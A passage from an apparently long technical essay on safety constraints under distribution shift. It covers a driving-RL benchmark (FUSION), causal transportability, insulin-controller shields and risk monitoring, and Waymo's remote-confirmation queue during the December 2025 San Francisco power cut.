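| Method | Ordinary traffic | Denser traffic |
|---|---|---|
| FUSION | 140.0 / 0.52 / 90% | 117.4 / 0.90 / 82% |
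| BCQ-Lag | 111.4 / 0.89 / 79% | 122.7 / 6.22 / 39% |
| BEAR-Lag | 109.6 / 4.46 / 72% | 113.4 / 7.86 / 32% |
| CPQ | 9.0 / 1.05 / 0% | 7.5 / 0.71 / 0% |
| BNN | 118.6 / 4.46 / 74% | 113.4 / 19.16 / 59% |
| ICIL | 122.7 / 11.07 / 76% | 88.2 / 7.29 / 32% |
| GSA | 89.9 / 13.18 / 34% | 102.4 / 11.88 / 3% |
| Safe BC | 106.3 / 12.79 / 47% | 81.1 / 9.44 / 12% |

BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ are reinforcement learning methods with a cost limit, and the four below them imitate recorded drivers. BCQ-Lag is the clearest example of a constraint that didn't fit the new conditions. It had learned to stay within the limit in ordinary traffic, but in denser traffic its cost was seven times as high and its success rate halved. CPQ made the opposite error and was so cautious that it hardly left the starting area. A distribution-shift detector would probably have noticed the extra vehicles, but an operator couldn't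 have used its alarm to decide which policies to withdraw, because FUSION stayed within its limit on average under the same shift.

The cost figures are a weaker measure of crashes than they seem. A collision or leaving the road ends the trip, so together they can add at most 2 to its cost, and at least 17 of BNN's 19.16 must come from speeding. FUSION's average below 1 doesn't rule out crashes either, since it failed on 18% of trips in denser traffic by crashing, leaving the road or running out of time.

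To find out which parts of FUSION mattered, Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the results in denser traffic:

| Version | Reward | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 117.4 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Without the causal world model | 81.7 | 0.60 | 24% |
| Without bisimulation learning | 90.3 | 5.60 | 8% |
| With a shorter history | 98.6 | 0.79 | 34% |

The low cost comes from bisimulation learning, since cost rose sixfold without it. Without the causal world model, the vehicle had a slightly lower cost but reached its destination much less often. The ablations therefore suggest that the causal model helps the vehicle get through traffic rather than stay within the cost limit.

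Even that may overstate the contribution of causal structure, because the version without the world model only imitated recorded actions and wasn't trained to predict states, rewards or costs. The gain could therefore come from learning to predict these, with or without causal structure. A fairer comparison would use an equally large world model without the causal structure. FUSION also never tests whether a relation is the same across environments, and attention weights can reflect mere correlation. ICIL does look for causal features that are invariant across environments. It did much worse than FUSION, but it had no cost signal to learn from.

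*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that, with MetaDrive's default of 100 scenarios, test scenarios numbered 10,000 to 10,019 were really scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. There is no sign that this affected FUSION, whose denser traffic would have been new anyway. Lin and his co-authors list as limitations that they did not use a more realistic simulator such as CARLA and that bisimulation learning needs varied data to estimate the dynamics well.

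### Later driving systems

Research since FUSION has moved towards more realistic data and simulators, but it's still unclear how much causal structure contributes. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) gave driving agents a model that predicts future constraint violations, without any search for causes. The experiments used two collections of real traffic recordings, Waymo Open Motion and NuPlan. With the model, agents violated constraints less and succeeded more often, and they also did better on the collection they hadn't trained on. This suggests that predicting constraint violations explains some of FUSION's advantage.

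*CRRL* (2026) does use CARLA. It estimates a causal model from driving logs and uses that model when the vehicle has to recover from a fault or a dangerous state, while an ordinary learned policy handles normal driving. But as with the careful drivers' records, probabilities fitted to these logs predict the effect of a new action only if the causal diagram is right.

When a simulator replays a log, the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths even if the vehicle under test brakes hard. A simulator in which other cars react can supply the missing responses. In *CausalDrive* (2026), a model generates video of the road fast enough to train a policy inside it, and the other cars respond to what the vehicle does. Those responses may still be wrong on a new kind of road.

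Camera-based systems can also miss hazards if they ignore visual style. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that separate content, such as an object's position, from style, such as texture and lighting, and keep style from affecting their predictions. This works when style is irrelevant to the task, as wallpaper usually is, but on a road the shine of water or the whiteness of snow counts as style and may be the only visible sign of low grip.

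### Transportability

Invariant causal prediction is a method for finding stable mechanisms in data. Transportability instead starts from expert judgement about which mechanisms differ between the source and the target, and uses it to determine which source findings still apply in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim draw one causal diagram for both places and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ. Any unmarked variable is assumed to have the same mechanism in both.

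Their first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older. If the two cities differ only in age, the effect in New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where x is the treatment, y is the outcome, the sum runs over the age groups z, and the star refers to New York. The age-specific effects come from the trial, and the age distribution comes from New York's records. Nobody has to repeat the trial.

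The same formula can help with the forbidden shortcut over the frozen lake. Suppose trials with empty vehicles in the source found a crash risk of 50% on thin ice and 1% on thick ice. Drilling in the target shows thin ice on 20% of days. If ice of a given thickness is equally strong in both places, the risk in the target is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%. The road has a risk of 1%, so the operator should keep the rule or limit it to days when the ice is thin.

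The calculation depends on z being the cause and not just a sign of it. In another example, the researchers record language skill, which correlates with age, instead of age. If New Yorkers' scores differ only because they learn language skills earlier in life, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, but if the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting. The recorded data fit both explanations. Likewise, a camera may show more white roads in the target than in the source. The operator has nothing to correct if the cause is paint and a great deal to correct if it is snow, but can't tell which from the number of white roads.

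The method relies on knowledge that an operator may not have. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing which mechanisms differ between places is more demanding than drawing a causal diagram for one place. If every variable might differ, nothing carries over from the source. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) extends the theory to agents that choose actions and learn from several sources, but still assumes the diagram is known. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that one hidden difference can change two mechanisms at once, so an operator who marks only the obvious one as changed will reuse a finding that no longer holds.

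### What the training roads must contain

Invariant causal prediction needs less prior knowledge, but its training environments must vary the right things. Peters and his co-authors prove that, in linear models with normally distributed errors, the method can identify every direct cause if each candidate variable has an environment that changes it alone. One environment that disturbs all the candidates at once can also be enough. Changing something unrelated to the other variables doesn't help, so training on many roads that differ only in colour would not show what affects grip.

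Data from varied roads may not reveal what causes stopping distance if drivers adjust their speed to the surface. If careful drivers always stop in 5 m, stopping distance is the same on dry roads and snow, so the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test and the method finds no causes. To avoid this, the data must include driving without that adjustment, for example from drivers who keep the same speed on every surface of a closed test track.

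Training data can't show whether a variable matters if that variable never changes. Zhang and her co-authors give a counterexample in which an irrelevant variable has the same value in every training environment. An abstraction that keeps this variable works in training but fails in a target environment where the variable changes. The opposite mistake, leaving out a relevant variable because it never changed, is more dangerous. For example, if every test vehicle has new tyres, the data can't show that tyre wear matters.

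Two variables that always change together cause similar trouble. *When is Transfer Learning Possible?* (Phan, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of two inputs, but in training the second input is always twice the first. A program can then learn the formula "2 × first + 0.5 × second", which fits all the training data exactly. For inputs of 1 and 2, both formulas give 3. For inputs of 1 and 0, the true answer is 1, but the learned formula gives 2. The paper also proves that having only a few mechanisms change is neither necessary nor sufficient for successful transfer, so an operator can't infer that a constraint still holds just because only one thing changed.

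Hidden causes can make the test fail. Suppose no sensor records brake wear. In one city, drivers with worn brakes go slowly to compensate, and in another they don't. The recorded relation between speed and stopping distance then differs between the cities, although the physics is the same, so even the correct set of variables, speed and friction, can fail the test. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) proposes a weaker test for linear models that allows the model's errors to be related to the recorded variables, as long as that relation is the same in every environment. Here that relation differs between the cities, so the weaker test would fail too.

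When every set fails, the method returns nothing, which is harmless if the operator takes that to mean "unknown" rather than "nothing matters". A wrong set may also pass, but Peters et al. show that, under some further assumptions, the variables in the result are still, with high probability, at least indirect causes of the outcome.

Finally, the mechanism of the hazard may change. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) states the assumption that the equation for the outcome is the same in every environment and only the distribution of the other variables may change. This assumption fails if a slower onboard computer delays braking by half a second. At 8.3 m/s on the dry road, the vehicle now needs 9.2 m to stop, while the formula based on speed and friction still predicts 5.0 m. Peters and his co-authors can allow for such a change in a few of the training environments, but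 not in an untested target environment.

Such a test can be run safely at low speed. At 3 m/s on the same road, the formula predicts a stopping distance of 0.7 m, but the vehicle with the slower computer would need 2.2 m. A few slow stops would reveal the difference before anyone relied on the limit at full speed.

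## Distribution-shift tests and insulin controllers for new patients

A vehicle can make a few slow test stops, but there is no equally harmless way to test how strongly a new patient responds to insulin. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and too little leaves it high. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured what happens when a controller trained on one patient treats others.

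The tests used a simulator with 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) and three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Every five minutes the controller recommends how much insulin and carbohydrate the patient should take. It receives glucose readings and a record of recent doses and meals, but no direct measure of how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how fast the patient absorbs it.

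For each combination of age group and condition, eight safe-learning algorithms each trained a controller on one patient under a cost budget. The controllers then treated the other nine patients in that group for seven simulated days. The clinical measures of safety are time in range and a risk index. Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and it should be above 80%. The risk index should be below 5. It is zero at a glucose level of about 112 mg/dL and reaches about 8 at either end of the target range.

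| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
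| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. They lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range, which for CPO means about two and a half more hours out of range each day. The eighth, PCPO, never learned to control glucose, so its result reflects failed training and is not evidence about transfer.

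Training on one patient is a harsh test, and a controller trained on several would probably have degraded less. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients are scarce. The misfitting constraint is clearly too weak, like the dry-road speed limit on snow. Low and high glucose are as harmful to the new patients as to the old ones, but the controllers' learned caution no longer prevented them.

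### A shield that checks each dose

Engineers can harden a policy before transfer, as in the simulator experiments. Kwon and colleagues instead left the policy alone and added a run-time shield, a program that checks each recommendation before it reaches the patient. What the shield does depends on the current glucose level:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it calls for carbohydrate (15 g, for example) and blocks insulin, without making any prediction.
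- From 60 up to 80, it leaves the policy in charge, because small errors in the readings made the predictive check over-correct in this zone.
- At 80 or above, it takes the doses that the policy favours most, pairs each with every meal size and predicts the patient's glucose over the period ahead. It penalises any combination that would take glucose below 80 or above an upper threshold set a little under 180.

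The predictions come from a neural network that has learned a set of typical glucose responses. It combines these responses using weights fitted to the patient's recent records, so the shield can adapt to a new patient without retraining.

The shield's guarantee against low glucose relies on a margin of 10 between its threshold of 80 and the clinical limit of 70. Suppose that, with probability 1 − α, the network never overestimates glucose by more than 10 during the period it predicts. The shield permits an action only if the lowest predicted value is at least 80, so the lowest real value is at least 70 with the same probability.

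The network is probably not that accurate on new patients. Its typical prediction error in the main accuracy test was 4.4 mg/dL, and Kwon and colleagues set the margin at roughly twice that. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. Unless nearly all of those errors were underestimates, the condition for the guarantee often fails in these groups. The shield can still help, because it may rank a large dose as riskier than a small one even when both predictions are inaccurate.

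The guarantee also covers only permitted actions, and the shield makes other actions less likely but still possible. Its mildest penalty divides the odds of a flagged action by about 150. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a 99% probability, that penalty lowers it only to 40%. The strongest penalty divides the odds by about 3 million, which effectively bans the action.

The largest gains were in type 2 patients with a pump, whose time in range rose by 13.5 points with CPO, to 95%, and by 14.2 points with PPO-Lag, to 93%. In type 1 patients, the gains were about 5 points with CPO and 8 with PPO-Lag. In type 2 patients without a pump, they were about 5 and 4 points, and glucose levels also became more variable with PPO-Lag. In a separate test, the simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, and the shield still added 4 to 5 points for both algorithms. The shield did little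 for PCPO, whose time in range stayed below 46% in every condition because there were few good recommendations to choose from.

Kwon and colleagues compared this predictive shield with one that uses fixed rules like those in commercial pumps, such as withholding insulin whenever glucose is below 100 and falling. In type 1 patients treated by CPO, the fixed rules cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1% and worsened the risk index. The predictive shield left more lows (5.5%) but almost no highs, and it had a better risk index than the fixed rules or no shield. A doctor who considered lows far worse than highs might still choose the fixed rules for some patients.

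Shields are also used outside medicine. In *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026), a filter for a four-legged robot checks that the robot could still brake to a stop without a collision after each command. The robot reached its goal in 73% and 77% of trials on two real courses. The filter relies on a model of how the robot will respond, just as the insulin shield relies on a model of the patient, so both assume that their model still holds in each new environment.

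### What a test on the inputs would have shown

Kwon and colleagues did not run a shift detector on their patients, but we can estimate what one would have detected.

The usual starting point is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to tell source records from target records. If the two distributions are identical, the classifier is right half the time. On 1,000 fresh records it would score above 52.6% by luck only 5% of the time, so a higher score counts as evidence of a shift. On a million records, a score of 50.1% is enough, so with enough data the test will detect differences far too small to matter.

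Even a large difference may be harmless. Suppose a new patient eats dinner at 9 p.m. and the training patient ate at 6 p.m. The times of meals, doses and glucose peaks all move, so the test detects a shift, but insulin works the same way and the controller may still work well. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) makes the general point that methods that monitor only the inputs are vulnerable to benign changes.

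The test can also miss a dangerous difference. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the training patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the new patient's by 60. Both are at 200, with the same recent meals and doses, and the controller recommends three units. The training patient falls to 80 and the new patient to 20, which is life-threatening. The inputs available at the time of the decision don't distinguish the two patients. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) states formally that nobody can identify a change purely in the relation between inputs and outcomes without outcome data.

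Distribution-shift tests work slightly better for an insulin controller, because each outcome becomes part of the next input. An unusual fall in a new patient's glucose appears in later readings, and a detector may react. But by then the patient has already had low blood sugar, and a late dinner would set off the same alarm.

With only one training patient per group, an input test would probably have flagged nearly every new patient. Those warnings would be justified, since new patients differ from the one the controller was trained on, but they wouldn't help a doctor decide which patients are in danger. Counting how often the shield steps in would not have helped much either, because the rate was lowest for PCPO, the worst controller. The shield acted on 17% of PCPO's decisions, compared with 28% to 34% for the other algorithms.

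A cost-based bisimulation distance would have distinguished the late dinner from the stronger response to insulin, since only the second changes what a dose does. But computing it requires knowing the new patient's dynamics. In causal terms, the mechanism linking dose to glucose differs between patients because insulin sensitivity is hidden. A doctor who could measure sensitivity could recalculate the dose from it, just as a vehicle can recalculate its speed limit from friction.

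### Testing whether harm has risen

Another approach is to ignore the inputs and monitor the harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, start from a loss between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. For insulin, the loss could be 1 when a reading is out of range and 0 otherwise. The risk R is the average loss to expect, and the test compares two hypotheses:

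H₀: R(target) ≤ R(source) + ε
H₁: R(target) > R(source) + ε

Here ε is the largest increase in risk that the operator will tolerate. A shift that raises the risk by no more than ε counts as benign, however different the data look.

The test takes three steps:

1. From the source data, calculate an upper confidence limit U on the source risk.
2. After each new outcome in the target, calculate a lower confidence limit L on the target risk.
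3. Raise an alarm as soon as L is greater than U + ε.

If H₀ is true, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, however long the monitoring lasts. This is because a false alarm can happen only if the true source risk is above U or the true target risk is at some point below L, and the operator sets these limits so that the probabilities of the two failures add up to δ.

The guarantee holds for the whole period only because L is a limit that stays valid under repeated checking. An ordinary 90% confidence limit is wrong 10% of the time if someone checks it once. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed one as data came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

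Their experiments show that visible change is a poor predictor of harm. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images with various distortions, setting a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digit to a different position was consistently harmful, though to a person it looks like the most innocent of the distortions. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs of objects, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A detector that reacts to any change in the images could have fired at all three levels.

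Under CPO, out-of-range readings rose from 12.7% for training patients to 23.3% for new patients. With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 17.7%, so this test would eventually have raised an alarm. It would probably have raised none for PCPO, whose new patients did slightly better than its training patients but were still out of range 61% of the time. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this by letting the operator use a fixed limit, such as 20%, instead of one relative to the source. For an inherited constraint, the fixed limit seems safer because it doesn't depend on the source having been acceptable.

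When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. If a patient spends 3% of the time out of range for 100 days and then 10%, the average takes another 40 days to reach 5%. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, reduce this problem by also working backwards from the newest reading and raising an alarm when the older and newer data give incompatible estimates. With this method, however, false alarms recur. At an error setting of 0.001, the guaranteed average time between them is only 500 readings, or less than two days at one reading every five minutes.

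### Monitoring with fewer labels

A harm-based test requires the true outcome (the label), which is often hard to obtain. Even a glucose sensor only approximates it. The simulator's sensor can drift by 10% in either direction, so a true value of 75 may appear as anything from about 68 to 83. A blood test is more accurate, but it is impractical to repeat every five minutes.

Prediction-powered monitoring combines many cheap labels with a few true ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, test essentially the same hypotheses as Podkopaev and Ramdas but estimate the target risk as

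risk from cheap labels + (risk from true labels − risk from cheap labels on the same cases)

Suppose the sensor shows low glucose in 4% of all readings. A nurse takes 200 blood tests, and 5% of them show low glucose, compared with 3% of the sensor readings taken at the same moments. The sensor underestimates the rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%. Zhang and colleagues also weight the proxy labels (here, the sensor readings) by how well they have agreed with the true labels so far.

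The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the proxy labels are inaccurate, because the correction removes their bias on average. Inaccurate labels only make the monitor slower to raise an alarm, though it can then be slower than a monitor that uses true labels alone.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The gains were real but modest:

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
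|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images under growing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| A language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The delay between passing the limit and raising the alarm fell by about a fifth in the first task and an eighth in the second. Generating labels with a stronger model made the alarm earlier still, at about step 450 in the language task. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm in the image test. Most of the experiments permitted a false alarm in up to 25% of runs. A hospital would probably want a much lower rate and would then have to wait longer for each alarm.

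### How long a patient would wait

The following illustration gives a sense of scale. Suppose a doctor tolerates harmful glucose readings 3% of the time, and for a new patient the true rate is 5%. The doctor wants 95% confidence that the rate is above 3%. A simple formula, Hoeffding's bound, gives the number of independent readings at which an observed rate of 5% would be enough:

n = ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 3,750

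A glucose monitor that takes a reading every five minutes, like the one in *Association between islet β-cell function and time in range*, produces 288 readings a day, so the doctor needs 13 days of data. During that time the patient spends almost 16 hours at harmful levels, about six hours more than the doctor was willing to accept.

Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it ignores the low variance of rare events. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that use this low variance detect harm much sooner. A rough normal approximation needs only about 320 independent readings, or just over a day of data. Both figures are for a single check at a time chosen in advance, and continuous monitoring takes more data.

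Real readings are correlated, which makes the wait longer again. Someone whose glucose is low now will probably still be low in five minutes. If only readings an hour apart were effectively independent, the normal approximation would take 13 days and Hoeffding's bound five months. A doctor who ignored the correlation would get alarms sooner, but many more of them would be false, because the guarantees above assume independent data.

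Clinical practice suggests a similar timescale. The international consensus on glucose monitoring, cited in *Investigating the value of glucodensity analysis of continuous glucose monitoring data*, supports collecting at least about 70% of possible readings over 14 days. The right length is still under debate. In *An analytical approach to determine the optimal duration of continuous glucose monitoring*, Camerlingo, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020) derived a formula relating recording length to the error in estimated time at low glucose.

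Pooling readings across patients is much faster, since a thousand new patients would produce 3,750 readings in 20 minutes. But the average can hide the people who most need help. If 990 patients have harmful readings 3% of the time and ten have them half the time, the pooled rate is about 3.5%, so a monitor with a 5% limit probably wouldn't fire.

### From an alarm to a new rule

Suppose the alarm is genuine and low glucose has become more common. Several causes would produce the same rise, and each needs a different response:

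| Cause | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The patient is more sensitive to insulin | Smaller doses |
| The patient absorbs insulin more slowly | Longer gaps between doses |
| The patient skips meals that the controller expects | Better information about meals |
| The sensor reads too low | A new sensor, with the dosing rules unchanged |

Choosing the wrong response can do harm. If the sensor is at fault and the doctor cuts the doses, a patient whose glucose was fine will start to run high. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) traces the same shift to either a change in the population or a fault in the data, so testers need to know which mechanism changed. Its method reproduces the observed changes on older data with known outcomes and estimates how much a repair would help. In experiments on real data with simulated faults,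 separating the two sources generally improved the estimates.

Some detectors can partly diagnose a shift. The monitor in *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) scores changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It classified every change correctly in 40 runs on artificial data, whereas standard input-based detectors miss every change that affects only the relation. An operator can also monitor each kind of harm separately. Time in range doesn't distinguish low blood glucose from high, but in CPO's new type 1 patients the lows were far more common, which suggests too much insulin.

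A doctor who knows that the relation between dose and glucose has changed can narrow the search for the problem, but still doesn't know whether the dose, the timing or the low-glucose cut-off is now wrong, or what the new number should be. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the related criticism that none of the recent harmful-shift detectors connects an alarm to a procedure for responding to it. It therefore makes sense to treat an alarm as the start of a review, and to keep the shield or a more cautious dose in place until the review is finished.

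A lack of alarms from the detector is even harder to interpret when deciding whether to drop a constraint. While a shield is running, the harm rate depends on both the controller and the shield. If lows are rare, the patient may not need the shield, or the shield may be preventing them. More monitoring under the same conditions can't tell these explanations apart. One way to do so is to record the doses that the shield changed and use a model checked against this patient's own data to estimate what would have happened without the changes.

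## Waymo's confirmation checks in the San Francisco power cut

The insulin shield works the same way however many patients use it, but some safety checks can be overloaded because every machine that runs them relies on the same group of people. This happened to a check used by the robotaxi company Waymo in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, and Waymo said it was now refining them to match its current scale.

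### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The power cut began with a fire at a substation. The serious outage started at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, when around 130,000 customers had no electricity (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and Waymo reports no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

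*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) includes an account from one passenger, Michele Riva. His car had handled quieter streets, but a minute from his destination it stopped at a busy junction where the lights were out and many people were crossing. He spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support, then got out and walked.

Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. This figure can include many stops by the same car, as well as stops for ordinary traffic, but some later accounts misreported it as 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) objected that Waymo had not disclosed how many requests its cars sent, how long the answers took or how many cars stalled while waiting, so outsiders can't work out how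 much of the disruption the checks caused.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The first problem came at 2:20 p.m., when firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency admits that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage itself.

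### A queue that grows with the fleet

The check is meant to stop a car from entering a junction when it isn't safe. That hazard was still present during the outage, but the constraint no longer fit. The check works only if the answer comes quickly, because a car waiting in a traffic lane obstructs traffic. A dark signal looked the same to each car as it always had, and no car could detect with its own sensors how many others were requesting confirmation at the same time.

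In a hypothetical example, 20 remote staff who each clear two requests a minute can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, nearly every car gets an answer within seconds. If requests double to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour it reaches 600, and a new request waits 600/40 = 15 minutes.

This assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car sends no new ones. If each car drives for ten minutes between requests, the staff's 40 answers a minute can keep at most 400 cars moving, and the rest wait. For a fleet of N cars, with N well above 400, the wait settles at N/40 − 10 minutes.

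| Cars in the area | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 10 | About half a minute |
| 600 | 400 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 15 minutes |

Beyond 400 cars, each extra car adds one more stationary vehicle without increasing the total amount of driving. The longer wait raises C, the burden of keeping the check, in the keep-or-drop threshold C/(C + L), even if the danger at any one junction is unchanged.

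A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If requests fell from 60 to 10 a minute, the staff would need another 20 minutes to clear a backlog of 600. After the service stopped on 20 December, the cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot, often past more dark signals. This may be why the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

The order in which requests are answered also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking one another. He suspects that the industry's systems for sorting requests are inadequate and treat each car as independent. If the car at the front of a line of robotaxis is 300th in the queue for an answer, answering the car behind it first won't get either car moving.

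### One car and the whole fleet

Suppose a designer had computed a bisimulation metric for a single car, describing it only by its surroundings and taking the dynamics from earlier outages. The distance between this dark signal and the earlier ones would have been 0, because the same actions used to lead to the same results, though "ask and wait" no longer did. If the description also includes the length of the queue, the distance reflects this change. For example, suppose each minute in the road carries a penalty of 1, discounted by γ = 0.9 per minute. The total penalty is 1 for a one-minute wait and 7.9 for a 15-minute wait, so the distance is 6.9. But a designer modelling one car at a time has little reason to include a queue.

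A distribution-shift test on one car's inputs might have raised an alarm, since 7,000 crossings among 829 cars is more than eight dark signals per car on average, but it could also have raised one in a smaller outage, when the checks worked well. For the fleet, the obvious quantity to monitor is requests per minute, and Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases. The alert would be most useful if it compared requests with the number staff can handle. In the example, staff can keep up when requests rise from 5 a minute to 35, but a smaller rise from 35 to 45 starts a backlog.

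Causal invariance describes the fleet's problem well. The relation between requests, staff and waiting time can be the same at noon and at 5:30 p.m., with only the number of requests changing. Similarly, the relation between speed, grip and stopping distance is the same on snow. A program would have had trouble learning this from past records. One car's log doesn't contain the other cars' requests. Even in records of the whole fleet, a rise from 20 to 35 requests a minute would hardly affect the wait, so the number of requests would seem not to matter. Waymo would have needed records of an earlier overload, a simulation or a calculation like the one above.

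### Dropping the check, adding context or adding staff

Dropping the check would end the queue, but it would also remove a safeguard for cars that can't confidently recognise a dead signal. Waymo says its cars can do so "in most contexts", and the check covers the rest. Whether it is worth keeping depends on how often a remote worker stops a car from doing something dangerous, a figure Waymo's filing doesn't give. Dropping the check would be reckless if this happens once in a hundred requests, but a rate of once in a million would hardly justify a traffic jam.

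Waymo chose to give its cars more context. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which reduces requests from the cars there. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management said that cars no longer need to request confirmation at dark signals in a regionwide outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the first queue example, preventing a third of the 60 requests would be enough to stop the backlog from growing. Presumably a car can still request confirmation at an isolated dark signal, when the staff have time to answer.

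This seems better than dropping the check everywhere, but it has weaknesses. It removes the human check where the streets are most chaotic, such as the crowded junction where Riva's car stopped. The cars also have to receive the information, and the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). And the new context won't help when something other than a blackout causes a surge in requests for assistance.

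Adding staff would preserve the human check. In the example, 30 people instead of 20 could handle 60 requests a minute. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports Waymo's figures as 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. If all 829 cars in the outage area had asked at once and each answer had taken half a minute, 70 operators would have needed about six minutes, even if they had ignored every other city. Waymo told the hearing that it can increase the number of operators when demand rises, but it could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. The drawback is that Waymo has to have enough staff for the hour of highest demand, and that number rises as the fleet grows.

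Waymo could combine any of these with a limit on the wait. For instance, a car with no answer after a minute could look for a place to pull over. Smith has argued for years that the standard definitions of driving automation should set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system must cope without one.

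### The critics' case

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure entirely foreseeable. He told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Reuters' *Blackout exposes robotaxi emergency gaps* (2025), Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings propose additional permits for operators whose fleets exceed a certain size. The SFMTA also wants emergency-planning duties to increase with fleet size, and the law professor Matthew Wansley wants regulators to make companies take part in simulated emergencies.

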